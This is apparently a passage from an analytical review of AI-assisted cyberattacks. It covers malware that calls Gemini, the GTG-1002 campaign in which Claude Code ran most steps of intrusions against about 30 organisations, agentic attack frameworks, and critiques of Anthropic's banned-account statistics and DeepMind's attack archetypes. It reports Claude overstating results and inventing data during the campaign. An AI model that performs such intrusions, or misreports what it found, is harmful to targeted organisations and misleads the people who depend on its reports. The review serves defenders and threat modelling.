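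By February 2026 Google had found another program, HONESTCUE, which used Gemini to generate code that would download and run a second piece of malware. Google suspected that its author was one person or a small group with modest skills, still testing the idea. Google also concluded that state-backed groups had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities". This is consistent with its November announcement of "novel AI-enabled malware", because the February judgement concerned the overall threat, and a program can be new without changing that much.

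PROMPTSPY, which the security firm ESET discovered, gave the model a larger role than PROMPTSTEAL, whose author had decided in advance what the model should help with. It infects Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and carries out the taps and swipes that Gemini returns. Its operators can supply a new goal, and the model works out the steps. In May 2026 Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store and did not say how many phones the program had infected, so the case is better evidence of what attackers can build than of harm.

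### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. Anthropic's account rests mainly on its own records, and some outside researchers have disputed it.

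The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude made for programming that can run commands and operate other software. The operators had built a framework that divided the work among several copies of Claude, recorded the progress of each attack and collected the results. With this record, an attack could resume after a break without anyone having to reconstruct what had happened. The table shows how people and Claude divided the work.

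| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for weaknesses | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, prepared and tested a way to exploit it, and wrote up the results | Reviewed the results and approved the attack |
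| Spreading through the network | Collected login details and tested what they gave access to | Reviewed the details and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently handed lasting access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work independently, based on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak the framework made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is too fast for a person to direct each step. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude worked for one to four hours on breaking into a system, and people spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours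 on extracting a database, and people spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore account for at most about 14% of the total time in each example (10 of 70 minutes in the first and 20 of 140 in the second).

The 80–90% is a share of the work done in this campaign, not of the labour the group saved. A team without AI would probably have left many of the requests to ordinary scanning software or never made them. The figure also does not weight tasks by importance. People made few decisions, but they chose the targets and decided whether an attack should go further.

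Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not say how often these errors happened or how many intrusions failed because of them. A modeller can conclude that running more attacks at once would give people more checking to do, but cannot calculate how much.

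Anthropic had described a less autonomous case in August 2025 under the name "vibe hacking", a play on "vibe coding", or letting an AI write one's software. The attacker, whom Anthropic identified in June, got into organisations' internal networks through compromised VPNs, the private connections that staff use to work remotely. People still directed those intrusions. In GTG-1002, people mostly approved the next stage of an attack and left the steps within each stage to Claude, which Anthropic saw as a significant escalation. But the two cases involved different attackers and came only about three months apart, so comparing them can't establish how quickly attackers in general were changing.

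### Ready-made attack frameworks

GTG-1002 used mostly ordinary, open-source tools made for security testing. The group's own contribution was largely the software that connected those tools to Claude. Anthropic expected the method to spread because an attacker who could obtain or copy such software would not need to invent new hacking techniques.

By late 2025 attackers had also begun to try out agentic penetration-testing frameworks that other people had built. In a penetration test, a security company tries to break into a client's systems with the client's permission. An agentic framework lets an AI model choose and run the tools for the test, and it works equally well on a system whose owner has not given permission.

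Google's reports show these frameworks spreading over about a year. In February 2026, Google reported that APT31, a Chinese state-backed group, had tried one with Gemini in late 2025 while examining specific targets in the United States. Google had also found a tool whose sellers claimed it could create and maintain autonomous agents, but it had no evidence that anyone had used those abilities in a real attack. Anthropic had published its account of GTG-1002 three months before that report. The two companies were looking at different models and groups, so Google's lack of evidence was no reason to doubt that agentic attacks had begun elsewhere.

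In May 2026 Google described a suspected Chinese group that used two public frameworks against a Japanese technology company and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. The frameworks searched for weaknesses and checked which ones were real, switching between tools with little human oversight. Google did not report that the group broke into either target. By the end of October, Google and Mandiant were publishing advice on responding to "highly-automated intrusions" that use such frameworks. Only seven weeks earlier, Google had written that the most advanced attackers were beginning to adopt agents.

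Google regards a later case as the first fully automated cyberattack. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* that the threat from autonomous AI has reached Stage 5 on Google's scale, where AI carries out several phases of an attack but at least one human operator is still involved. The two descriptions are compatible if people set up and start a system that then completes the attack by itself. A threat model should therefore still include people who choose the targets and decide what to do with the results.

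Google also reports that attackers use AI systems to monitor software updates, identify the flaw each update repairs, and prepare attacks on anyone who has not yet installed it, without human involvement. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in a company statement quoted by Mancini that attackers were exploiting known problems faster and on a larger scale, without depending on "groundbreaking methods". For a threat model, this means that organisations have less and less time to install updates, even if the list of techniques stays the same.

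The new tools are fast, but Otto reports that they are also noisy and leave plenty of traces for investigators. Similarly, the sustained activity of GTG-1002's campaign eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Because agentic attacks are easier to detect, the published cases probably overstate how many AI-assisted attacks are agentic.

### State groups, criminals and lone operators

State-backed groups dominate the early reports because Microsoft, OpenAI and Google started by looking at groups they already knew. In those reports, criminals appear mainly as buyers and sellers of AI services. Google followed advertisements on English- and Russian-language criminal forums during 2025 and found that sellers promoted nearly every notable AI tool as a help with phishing. The free versions carried advertising, and subscribers got extra features. The forum advertisements are useful evidence of what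 sellers expected criminals to want but weak evidence of what criminals did, since a seller can exaggerate what a tool does or fail to find customers.

By May 2026, criminals had caught up with state groups in at least one respect. Those behind the mass attack that Google helped to prevent were the first threat actor it had found with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that it believed AI had helped to develop. Google had also seen Chinese and North Korean state groups working hard to find flaws with AI. As far as anyone outside those governments can tell, criminals had such an exploit first, contrary to any threat model that assumes new methods start with governments and reach criminals later.

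The clearest remaining difference is what the attackers want. GTG-1002 chose particular organisations, sorted their data by intelligence value and apparently passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Early discovery would defeat much of that purpose. A criminal who attacks many victims for money can still profit after losing some of them, so a fast and noisy agent probably suits criminals better than spies. GTG-1002 still accepted the risk, perhaps because attacking 30 organisations more quietly would have required too many people.

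The number of people involved is no longer a good indication of how many targets an attacker can pursue. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September 2026 report worked alone, yet pursued and broke into more organisations than the state-backed group GTG-1002 did. The activist had newer models, and the targets were probably easier to break into than the large technology companies and government agencies among GTG-1002's targets, so the comparison does not show that the activist was more capable. Still, someone building a threat model in 2024 would have had little reason to expect one person to attack so many organisations in a month.

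Some attackers, such as the undergraduates in the espionage group GTG-10007, don't fit neatly into one class. HONESTCUE's author used a method similar to that of other experimental malware, and Google could not connect the program to any known group. In such cases, it is safer to model the attacker's aims, resources and access to AI separately than to infer all three from a label such as "state-backed".

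### Attackers, models and publishers

Attackers who wanted to hand a whole intrusion to AI in February 2024 would have had trouble finding a model that could do it. OpenAI's judgement at the time was about GPT-4, which gave attackers only limited help in the company's tests. Claude Code, by contrast, could run commands and work for hours. Much of the difference between the 2024 cases and GTG-1002 therefore comes from the models available, and attackers may have wanted such help all along. Google reported that during 2024 APT42 asked Gemini to help prepare training material on how attack teams could use AI tools, so the group was interested before it had agents that could do much of the work.

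Following one group through several reports by the same company helps show how its behaviour changes. In 2024 APT42 mostly used Gemini to research publicly known flaws, prepare phishing campaigns and translate text. In late 2025 it was still using Gemini for research and phishing, but Google also found it developing new malware and specialised attack tools with Gemini. MUDDYCOAST, another Iranian group, moved from public tools to custom malware during 2025 and used Gemini for research to support the change, according to Google. Both comparisons avoid the problem that different companies see different attackers. However, they do not show how much of the change came from the groups' choices and how much from improvements in Gemini, which was a better programming assistant in late 2025 than a year and a half earlier.

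The publishers also changed what they looked at. Google's first study covered only the Gemini web application, so it could not have found PROMPTSTEAL, which sent its requests to Hugging Face, even if APT28 had already been using it. Because Google's later reports drew on more sources, an event that Google announces as a first may be new, or Google may only have begun to look where such events happen.

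OpenAI's reports changed in a different direction. Its first disclosure covered only state-linked hacking groups. In February 2025 it described two operations that appeared to come from China, one involving surveillance and the other Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. The table of contents of its February 2026 report lists several covert influence operations. A count of cyberattacks in these reports over time would therefore reflect OpenAI's choice of topics as well as attackers' behaviour.

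Companies also have reasons to emphasise what is new. A report that attackers are still using chatbots to correct their code would be of little use as a warning to defenders, and few journalists would cover it. Google announced its November 2026 findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product for countering such attacks. The promotion does not make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to rely more on the events described than on phrases such as "the era of autonomous attacks".

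The move to agentic attacks is nonetheless hard to explain as a change in reporting alone. Anthropic saw it in the logs of its own model, while Google and Mandiant saw it in intrusions that used public frameworks. Both companies described AI carrying out successive steps of an attack, which is a change in what attackers do. It is less certain when this change began. GTG-1002 is the earliest large case that Anthropic could document, but there may have been earlier ones on models that no company was monitoring.

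## What does a count of 832 banned accounts add?

Guru and colleagues coded 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, so they can give proportions that case reports cannot. Most accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from about a third in the first half of that period to more than half in the second. The technique counts are more reliable than the risk ratings, because Anthropic designed the rating scale, applied it to its own customers and had Claude do part of the grading.

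### How Anthropic coded the accounts

Anthropic coded its summaries of the accounts with version 18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time. The 13,873 observations cover all 14 tactics and include 482 techniques, counting the more specific forms of a technique separately. About 99% of the observations fall under the part of ATT&CK that covers organisations' computers and networks, and the rest concern mobile phones.

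The average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques, so Anthropic probably counted each technique once per account, however often the account used it. If so, a person who wrote one phishing email and a person who wrote thousands would add the same amount to the total. The counts would then show how many accounts tried a technique, but not how often they used it.

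Because Anthropic could code only well-documented accounts, the typical misuser probably sought help with fewer than 16 techniques.

### Preparing attacks and carrying them out

The table gives the share of accounts that used AI for each purpose. One account can appear in several rows.

| Purpose | Tactic or technique in ATT&CK | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening the victim's defences | Defense Evasion (whole tactic) | 84.4% |
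| Developing attack tools of any kind | T1587 | 69% |
| Developing malware in particular | T1587.001 | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | T1027 | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | T1005 | 55.9% |
| Disabling or tampering with security software | T1562 | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program's process | T1055 | 30.3% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | Lateral Movement (whole tactic) | 6.5% |

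The malware row covers 560 accounts and the lateral movement row covers 54. About 80% of all the accounts used Claude Code, so access through a tool that can run commands was normal and did not indicate an unusual attacker.

More than half of the accounts sought help with collecting data from a computer, but much of the data collection in the table may be a feature of malware that people were still writing, rather than a step taken after a break-in. A technique identifier describes what an action or a program does, not when the request came. If the thief from the earlier example asks for a program that copies customer files from any computer it runs on, an analyst could reasonably code the request as T1005 even though the thief hasn't broken into anything yet.

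The same problem affects the changes Guru and colleagues found over the year. Account discovery (finding out what user accounts a system has) rose by 8.9% between the first and second halves, and automated exfiltration (sending stolen data out) rose by 6.2%. Attack tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues think the techniques that rose imply that the attacker is already inside a network. That is true of some requests, but others may have come from people adding these functions to a program.

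The changes are also small. If 100 accounts sought help with phishing in the first half, a fall of 8.6% leaves about 91. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a shift from gaining access towards activity inside the network. The full study more cautiously describes a "subtle directional shift" and notes that the most common techniques, and how often people used them, did not change much. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, goes further than either and treats the fall in phishing as a sign that attackers have moved on to more significant uses. A fall of less than a tenth at one company is weak evidence for that conclusion.

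### Why so few accounts reached the later phases

Lateral movement, exfiltration, gaining higher privileges on a system, and causing damage together make up only 8.7% of the observations. There are several possible reasons for this, only one of which is that AI gives attackers little help once they are inside a network.

Many attackers may never get that far. An attacker whose phishing email fails has no network to move through, and someone who writes malware to sell doesn't need to move through one.

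Other attackers may carry out the later phases without Claude, using ordinary hacking tools or another model. Mishcon de Reya therefore thinks the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, though GTG-1002 used Claude for most phases of its campaign.

Anthropic may have been unable to see some later phases, for instance when somebody used Claude Code only to write a program and then ran it elsewhere. Bans also keep later phases out of the data when Anthropic closes an account while its owner is still writing malware. Closing accounts faster will therefore increase the proportion of the data that covers preparation.

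A threat modeller would respond differently to each of these explanations. If attackers rarely get inside, most of the damage will come from the few who do, and those few deserve close study. If attackers use other tools for the later phases, a developer's safeguards will do little to stop those phases. If bans end the record before the later phases, the safeguards may be working well, and attackers would use a model without them more often for those phases. Figures on how long each account was active before its ban would help test this last explanation. If accounts that stayed active for months also showed little lateral movement, early bans could not be the main reason it is rare in the record.

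### How the risk score works

Anthropic scored each account from 0 to 100 on its own scale, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). The score is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Maximum | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's capacity to help with the requested harm, and the type of access used |
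| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences, as classifiers and investigators assess them |

Claude grades technical skill from the account's prompts and use of tools. "Vulnerability" here refers to what the AI contributes, rather than the usual meaning of a weakness in the victim's system. Access through Claude Code or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests, earns the most points because both make attacks easier to automate. The total places an account in one of four tiers: low, medium, high or critical.

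Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks one ingredient will fail. But Anthropic wanted to know which accounts its defenders should look at first. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an attack program that could spread by itself. If this user gets 0 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, multiplying the scores gives zero and hides the case, while adding them gives 50. Addition also keeps an account visible if its owner has built working malware but has no known victim.

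The disadvantage is that the score does not rank accounts by the harm they did. An account with full marks for threat and vulnerability gets 70 points even if its impact is zero. An account with 15 points for each of those parts and the full 30 for impact gets 60. The first ranks higher, although only the second is known to have had serious consequences, or at least the potential for them.

Guru and colleagues accept this and say that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A modeller therefore cannot treat a score of 60 as a 60% chance of success, or as twice the harm of a score of 30. The score also does not measure uplift, because it does not compare the attacker with the same attacker working without AI. Guru and colleagues sometimes use it as a measure of uplift anyway.

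### Skill, breadth and lateral movement

Security teams often judge an attacker by technical skill and the number of techniques used. Guru and colleagues found that neither was closely related to the risk score. They removed the skill grade from the score before comparing it with skill, to avoid comparing skill partly with itself. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, and the correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that each factor alone could account for less than 8% of the variation in scores.

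Skill also made little difference to the number of techniques attackers used. Anthropic reports that the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. It attributes this to AI now doing technical work for people who could not do it themselves.

That may be right, but the way the data was produced could also weaken the correlation. Claude had to infer skill from what people typed, and an expert who gives a short instruction may look much like a beginner. Such errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. Selection can also weaken it, because an account is likely to enter the data if its owner is skilled enough to attract investigators or if its activity looks very harmful. Accounts with little skill and little harm would strengthen the correlation, but they mostly stay out. Skill may therefore predict risk better among all attackers than it does in these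 832 accounts. A threat model should allow for unskilled people who run serious attacks, but these figures don't justify ignoring skill.

Removing the skill grade hardly changed the ranking of accounts. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the original, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. This is good evidence that one disputable grade does not determine the results. But both rankings come from the same score, so their agreement does not show that the top accounts were the most dangerous.

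According to Guru and colleagues, lateral movement was the best marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that sought help with it had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Three other techniques were much more common among the highest-risk accounts than among all accounts: stealing passwords from a computer's memory or files, using remote access services, and leaving a hidden control program on a web server.

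Some of this result probably comes from how the score is calculated. A person who moves from one machine to another usually has a victim, which adds points for impact. Lateral movement in a live network also takes expertise, which raises the skill grade. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest "risk weight in our scoring". They removed skill from the score before comparing the two, but they report no similar test for lateral movement. The gap of about ten points could therefore reflect either greater danger or an assumption in the scoring that lateral movement is dangerous.

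Testing this would require a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the score, such as reports from victims. If accounts that sought help with lateral movement led to confirmed break-ins more often than other accounts with equally clear intent, the marker would be useful regardless of the score.

Even if lateral movement is a sound marker, it misses most of the accounts that concerned Anthropic. At least 33.5% of the 832 accounts, or about 279, scored medium or higher. Lateral movement could identify at most 54 of them, less than a fifth.

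The type of access made no detectable difference to the score, which is odd because the score includes points for it. Accounts that used only the chat interface missed those points, so they must have gained more elsewhere, unless the points are too few to matter. They may have gained more because a chat user has to do something more alarming than a Claude Code user to be noticed and investigated. Guru and colleagues conclude that the platform has no bearing on how risky an attacker's actions are, but they compared only accounts that Anthropic chose to ban and could describe in detail, which can't establish this for attackers in general.

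### The rise in higher-risk accounts

The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this increase of 22.6 percentage points. If the 832 accounts were split evenly between the two periods, random variation would rarely produce a difference of more than about seven points.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. How much better it would have to be can be worked out from the odds, which are the share of higher-risk accounts divided by the share of the rest:

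First half: 0.335 / 0.665 = 0.50

Second half: 0.561 / 0.439 = 1.28

The recorded odds rose about 2.5-fold. Under the earlier selection formula, they equal the true odds multiplied by r, where r is how many times likelier a higher-risk account is to be recorded than another account. For better detection to explain the whole rise, r would have had to grow 2.5-fold within about six months. If Anthropic had only become better at catching attackers of every kind, that would not explain the rise, because r would be unchanged.

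A smaller change in r would explain part of the rise. If r had become 1.5 times as large, the true odds would have risen about 1.7-fold. A true share of 33.5% would then have risen to 46% instead of 56.1%.

A 2.5-fold increase seems large for better detection alone to explain, but an account also had to leave enough detail for Anthropic to code it. If, relative to the rest, higher-risk accounts became 1.6 times as likely to be detected and 1.6 times as likely to leave enough detail, the two changes together would account for the increase. The second change could easily have happened as attackers let Claude run more of the work, because longer agentic sessions leave fuller records. Better recording seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, but it could explain a good part of it.

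The score could also have risen without any change in who was recorded or what they asked for. It includes points for the model's capacity to help with the requested harm, so ratings could rise whenever Anthropic releases a more capable version of Claude. Changes to the classifiers that help assess impact could have a similar effect. If the two halves of the period had equal numbers of accounts, a little under half of all accounts scored above the boundary between low and medium risk. That would put the boundary near the middle of the scores, which averaged 46.8, so a small increase could move many accounts into a higher tier. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding about six points to every account would produce the whole rise from 33.5% to 56.1% in the share above the boundary.

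This possibility deserves attention because the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose by more than 20 percentage points while the techniques changed little. The median stayed at 16, and the same techniques remained the most common. Guru and colleagues think the growth is concentrated among people who used AI for the most harmful activities, including lateral movement. But if each half of the year had 416 accounts, the number at medium risk or higher would have risen by about 94. Lateral movement cannot account for all of that increase, since only 54 accounts sought help with it in the whole year.

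Account discovery and automated exfiltration could appear more often because attackers used them more or because detection improved. Anthropic could test the second explanation by running its newest classifiers and scoring rules over the records from early 2025. If the share of higher-risk accounts still rose sharply, a change among attackers would be the most likely cause. Until then, a modeller can reasonably assume that serious misuse became more common among the accounts Anthropic could see, but should not put a 1.7-fold growth rate into a forecast. The figures are even weaker evidence about the number of attackers, because the higher-risk share can rise while the total falls.

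### What ATT&CK cannot record

GTG-1002, the group behind Anthropic's best-known espionage case, got the maximum score of 100. Anthropic recorded 30 techniques for it, across 13 of the 14 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk attackers had a comparable profile, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques, so the group would have looked fairly ordinary by ATT&CK alone.

ATT&CK lists what an attacker did but not who or what decided on each step. Two attackers might use the same 30 techniques. One asks a chatbot for help with each, then spends months carrying them out by hand against one company. The other connects a model to a set of tools and has it work through 30 companies at once, with a person approving the main decisions. Their lists of techniques would be identical, though the second attacker can do far more damage in the same time. Guru and colleagues think that the software connecting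 a model to its tools, which they call scaffolding, will become the best way to tell the most dangerous attackers from the rest as the individual techniques spread.

The score of 100 does not independently confirm this view, because Anthropic had investigated GTG-1002 at length before it published the scale. But GTG-1002's speed and number of simultaneous targets would matter to a threat model whatever score Anthropic gave it.

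ATT&CK codes also depend on who assigns them. MITRE's entry for the GTG-1002 campaign lists 26 techniques, while Anthropic counted 30. MITRE's description mentions lateral movement, but none of its 26 techniques belongs to the Lateral Movement tactic, whereas Anthropic recorded techniques that do. With MITRE's list, the highest-scoring attacker in Anthropic's study would lack the best marker of high risk that the study found. Anthropic had its own logs, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, if two careful organisations code the same campaign differently, small differences between catalogues may come from the coders rather than the attackers.

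Anthropic wants ATT&CK to add categories for autonomous and agentic behaviour that cut across the existing tactics, and said in June 2026 that it was discussing this with MITRE. One argument for leaving the scheme as it is is that defenders can often respond to an action without knowing whether a person or an AI agent took it. For example, the use of a stolen password may look the same to the company under attack in either case. But the distinction matters a great deal to a threat modeller, who has to estimate how many attacks one person can run.

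MITRE has released two major versions of ATT&CK since the one Anthropic used. The first came out in April 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic published its study. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) shows that this version split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes stealth as hiding from security tools that keep running, and impairment as disrupting them. Defense Evasion was the largest category in Anthropic's data, at 84.4% of accounts, and it no longer exists in ATT&CK. Anyone comparing the study with newer counts will have to recode those accounts, or compare individual techniques instead of tactics.

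The second version followed on 13 October 2026. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) announce new techniques that target or use AI, and add a campaign in which attackers broke into Mexican government systems with AI assistance. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks direct and indirect prompt injection as new techniques. Both use text to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. A report from a Japanese security news site, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), also mentions data theft through AI agents. MITRE's separate knowledge base, ATLAS, would not fill the gap either, because it deals with attacks on AI systems (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

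The additions that Rees and the Japanese report name don't include an identifier for an AI agent that runs successive phases of an attack. The need for one has grown since Anthropic's data ended in March 2026. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns* that Google had joined other authorities in warning organisations about a new generation of automated tools. For now, MITRE notes in the written description of the GTG-1002 campaign that people used agents to automate the work with minimal human involvement. Someone who only counts identifiers will miss this.

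## How did Google DeepMind turn 12,000 attempts into attack archetypes?

Lists of techniques record the separate actions in an attack, but a threat modeller also has to reason about whole attacks. An attack archetype is an attack chain that represents a class of attacks. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published seven archetypes, drawing partly on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They chose the seven by judgement, so the attempts give the archetypes only some support. The attempts don't support the cost estimates for each phase, which came from a separate survey about thirteen historical attacks.

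The researchers wanted to know which tests to give AI models. They reasoned that AI changes the threat largely by making attacks cheaper, so tests should focus on the most expensive phases of an attack. They picked representative attacks, estimated which phases were expensive, tested a model on the skills those phases require, and proposed a way to express the results as a change in attackers' costs.

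### Choosing the seven

The data on the attempts came from the Google Threat Intelligence Group and covered more than 20 countries. It isn't clear what counts as one attempt. The study's abstract describes them as "real-world instances of AI involvement in cyber incidents", which suggests that attacks took place. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), DeepMind's summary, describes them as attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which would include requests that led nowhere.

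The researchers also used Mandiant's data on breaches and a public list of major cyber incidents. Both can show what attacks did to their victims, which records of AI use often can't. It is unclear which public list the researchers used, because the study's citation names the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, but links to a University of Maryland database.

From this material they selected attacks that were common, did serious harm and were likely to benefit from AI.

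| Archetype | What the attacker does | Examples in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks a person into opening a file or giving up a password | Democratic National Committee leak, Facebook breach |
| Malware | Runs harmful software on the victim's machines | WannaCry, NotPetya |
| Denial of service | Overloads a service so that its users can't reach it | Attacks on Dyn and GitHub |
| Man-in-the-middle | Secretly intercepts or alters messages between two parties | Superfish, KRACK |
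| SQL injection | Enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text | Heartland, TalkTalk |
| Zero-day attack | Exploits a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about | Stuxnet, Sony hack |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants a harmful script in a web page that other people open | None |

A security expert could have written this list without seeing any of the 12,000 attempts. The categories have been familiar for years, and all the examples date from before ChatGPT. Two of the examples were not attacks in the usual sense. Superfish was advertising software that came installed on Lenovo laptops and weakened their encrypted connections, and KRACK was a weakness in Wi-Fi security that researchers discovered and published.

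Rodriguez and colleagues published no rule for assigning attempts to archetypes, and no clustering, a statistical method for grouping similar records. The categories overlap, so without a rule two analysts could easily sort the same records differently. A thief who emails a link to a false sign-in page and then leaves a remote-control program on the company's system has used both phishing and malware. Stuxnet appears under zero-day attacks, but it was also malware. Nobody outside Google can therefore work out how many of the 12,000 attempts belong to each archetype, or whether some belong to none. Marchal and colleagues, by contrast, explained how they had reviewed their press reports.

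Another problem is that the third criterion assumes part of what the study set out to discover. Attacks chosen because the researchers expect AI to help with them will probably show more help from AI than cyberattacks in general. If the researchers wrongly thought AI would not affect an attack, they would exclude it at the start, and no later test would reveal the mistake. For example, no archetype covers the job applications that North Korean groups prepared with Gemini.

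The list's familiar categories may well reflect the records, since most attackers Google observed in 2024 used AI for familiar tasks. Companies also already organise their defences around categories such as phishing and malware, so they can act more easily on results that use the same names. A list that covers the main dangers may be good enough for deciding what to test, even if nobody can reproduce it. The list is much weaker as evidence that these seven are the most common kinds of AI-assisted attack.

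An analyst could derive archetypes more transparently from Guru and colleagues' table of 832 accounts by grouping the accounts by the techniques they share, then checking whether the groups resemble Google DeepMind's seven archetypes. If most accounts fell into one large group that combined malware development, evasion and data collection, the seven archetypes would need rethinking, at least for Anthropic's users.

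Other developers also rely on experts' judgement. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes what it calls an emerging consensus on when a model's hacking abilities require stronger safeguards. It drew this consensus from discussions among experts at its member firms. Google DeepMind at least started with many observed attempts, even if it is hard to tell how it derived the seven archetypes from them.

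### Where attackers spend their time

For each archetype, the researchers listed the obstacles an attacker faces and the ways AI might remove them. A phishing attacker has to learn about the target, prepare something harmful and deliver it. In a denial-of-service attack, the difficulties include generating enough traffic, getting past the victim's defences and hiding where the attack comes from. In a zero-day attack, the main difficulty is finding a flaw that nobody else has found. The ways AI might help, such as personalising phishing emails or speeding up the search for flaws, are predictions. They are useful for deciding what to test, but they are not findings about any particular model.

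The cost figures come from a survey of ten security experts at Google, who estimated how many days of work each phase of thirteen historical attacks would have taken a median expert without AI. The researchers converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's cost.

With 250 working days in a year, one day of work costs $2,000. If an attack takes 100 days and reconnaissance takes 30 of them, reconnaissance costs $60,000 out of $200,000, or 30%, and is a bottleneck. The salary doesn't affect this percentage, because it multiplies every phase equally. The shares below are therefore shares of working time, and they leave out spending on things like servers or software bought from other criminals.

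| Phase | Average share of an attack's cost |
|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% |
| Delivery, exploitation, and command and control together | About 24% |
| Installation | 3.2% |

The shares of all seven phases add up to about 100%, and installation's share is well below the 10% threshold, which suggests that the researchers averaged each phase over all the attacks. If they had included only the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck, no average could have been lower than 10%.

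An average over all the attacks can hide large differences between them. For example, installation would average 3.2% of the cost even if it made up about 42% of the cost of one attack and none of the cost of the other twelve. A defender who ignored installation because of its low average might miss an attack in which it was the hardest part.

The decimals also make the shares look more precise than they can be. Attackers don't publish how long their work takes, so the experts had to estimate it from outside. If they overestimated the time for weaponisation by a factor of two, its true share would be about 22%. If they underestimated it by the same factor, the share would be about 53%. In either case, weaponisation would probably remain one of the most time-consuming phases, but no important decision should depend on its exact share.

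Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which explains why Google considered the model acceptable to release, appears to describe the same exercise or a continuation of it. According to the report, Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, data theft, espionage, worms and attacks on critical infrastructure. One or two experts reviewed each case, so the estimate for a single attack could depend on one person's opinion. The experts also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

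Choosing high-impact attacks makes sense for a company that wants to prevent severe harm, but the averages may not fit ordinary crime. The developers of a program like Stuxnet must have spent a great deal of time on weaponisation, while a criminal who buys finished malware on a forum spends almost none. A modeller studying such criminals would need new estimates.

### What cheaper phases would buy

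The shares make it possible to calculate how far AI could reduce the cost of an attack by making individual phases cheaper. If a phase takes a share s of the total cost, and AI cuts the cost of that phase by a fraction c, the total falls by s × c. When AI affects several phases, the savings add up:

total saving = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + ...

attacks affordable on the same budget = 1 / (1 − total saving)

The second line gives the number of attacks as a multiple of the number before.

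| What AI does | Fall in total cost | Attacks on the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the cost of installation | 3% | 1.03 times as many |
| Halves the cost of weaponisation | 18% | 1.22 times as many |
| Removes the cost of weaponisation | 36% | 1.56 times as many |
| Halves the costs of weaponisation, reconnaissance and actions on objectives | 36% | 1.57 times as many |
| Removes the costs of all three | 73% | 3.7 times as many |

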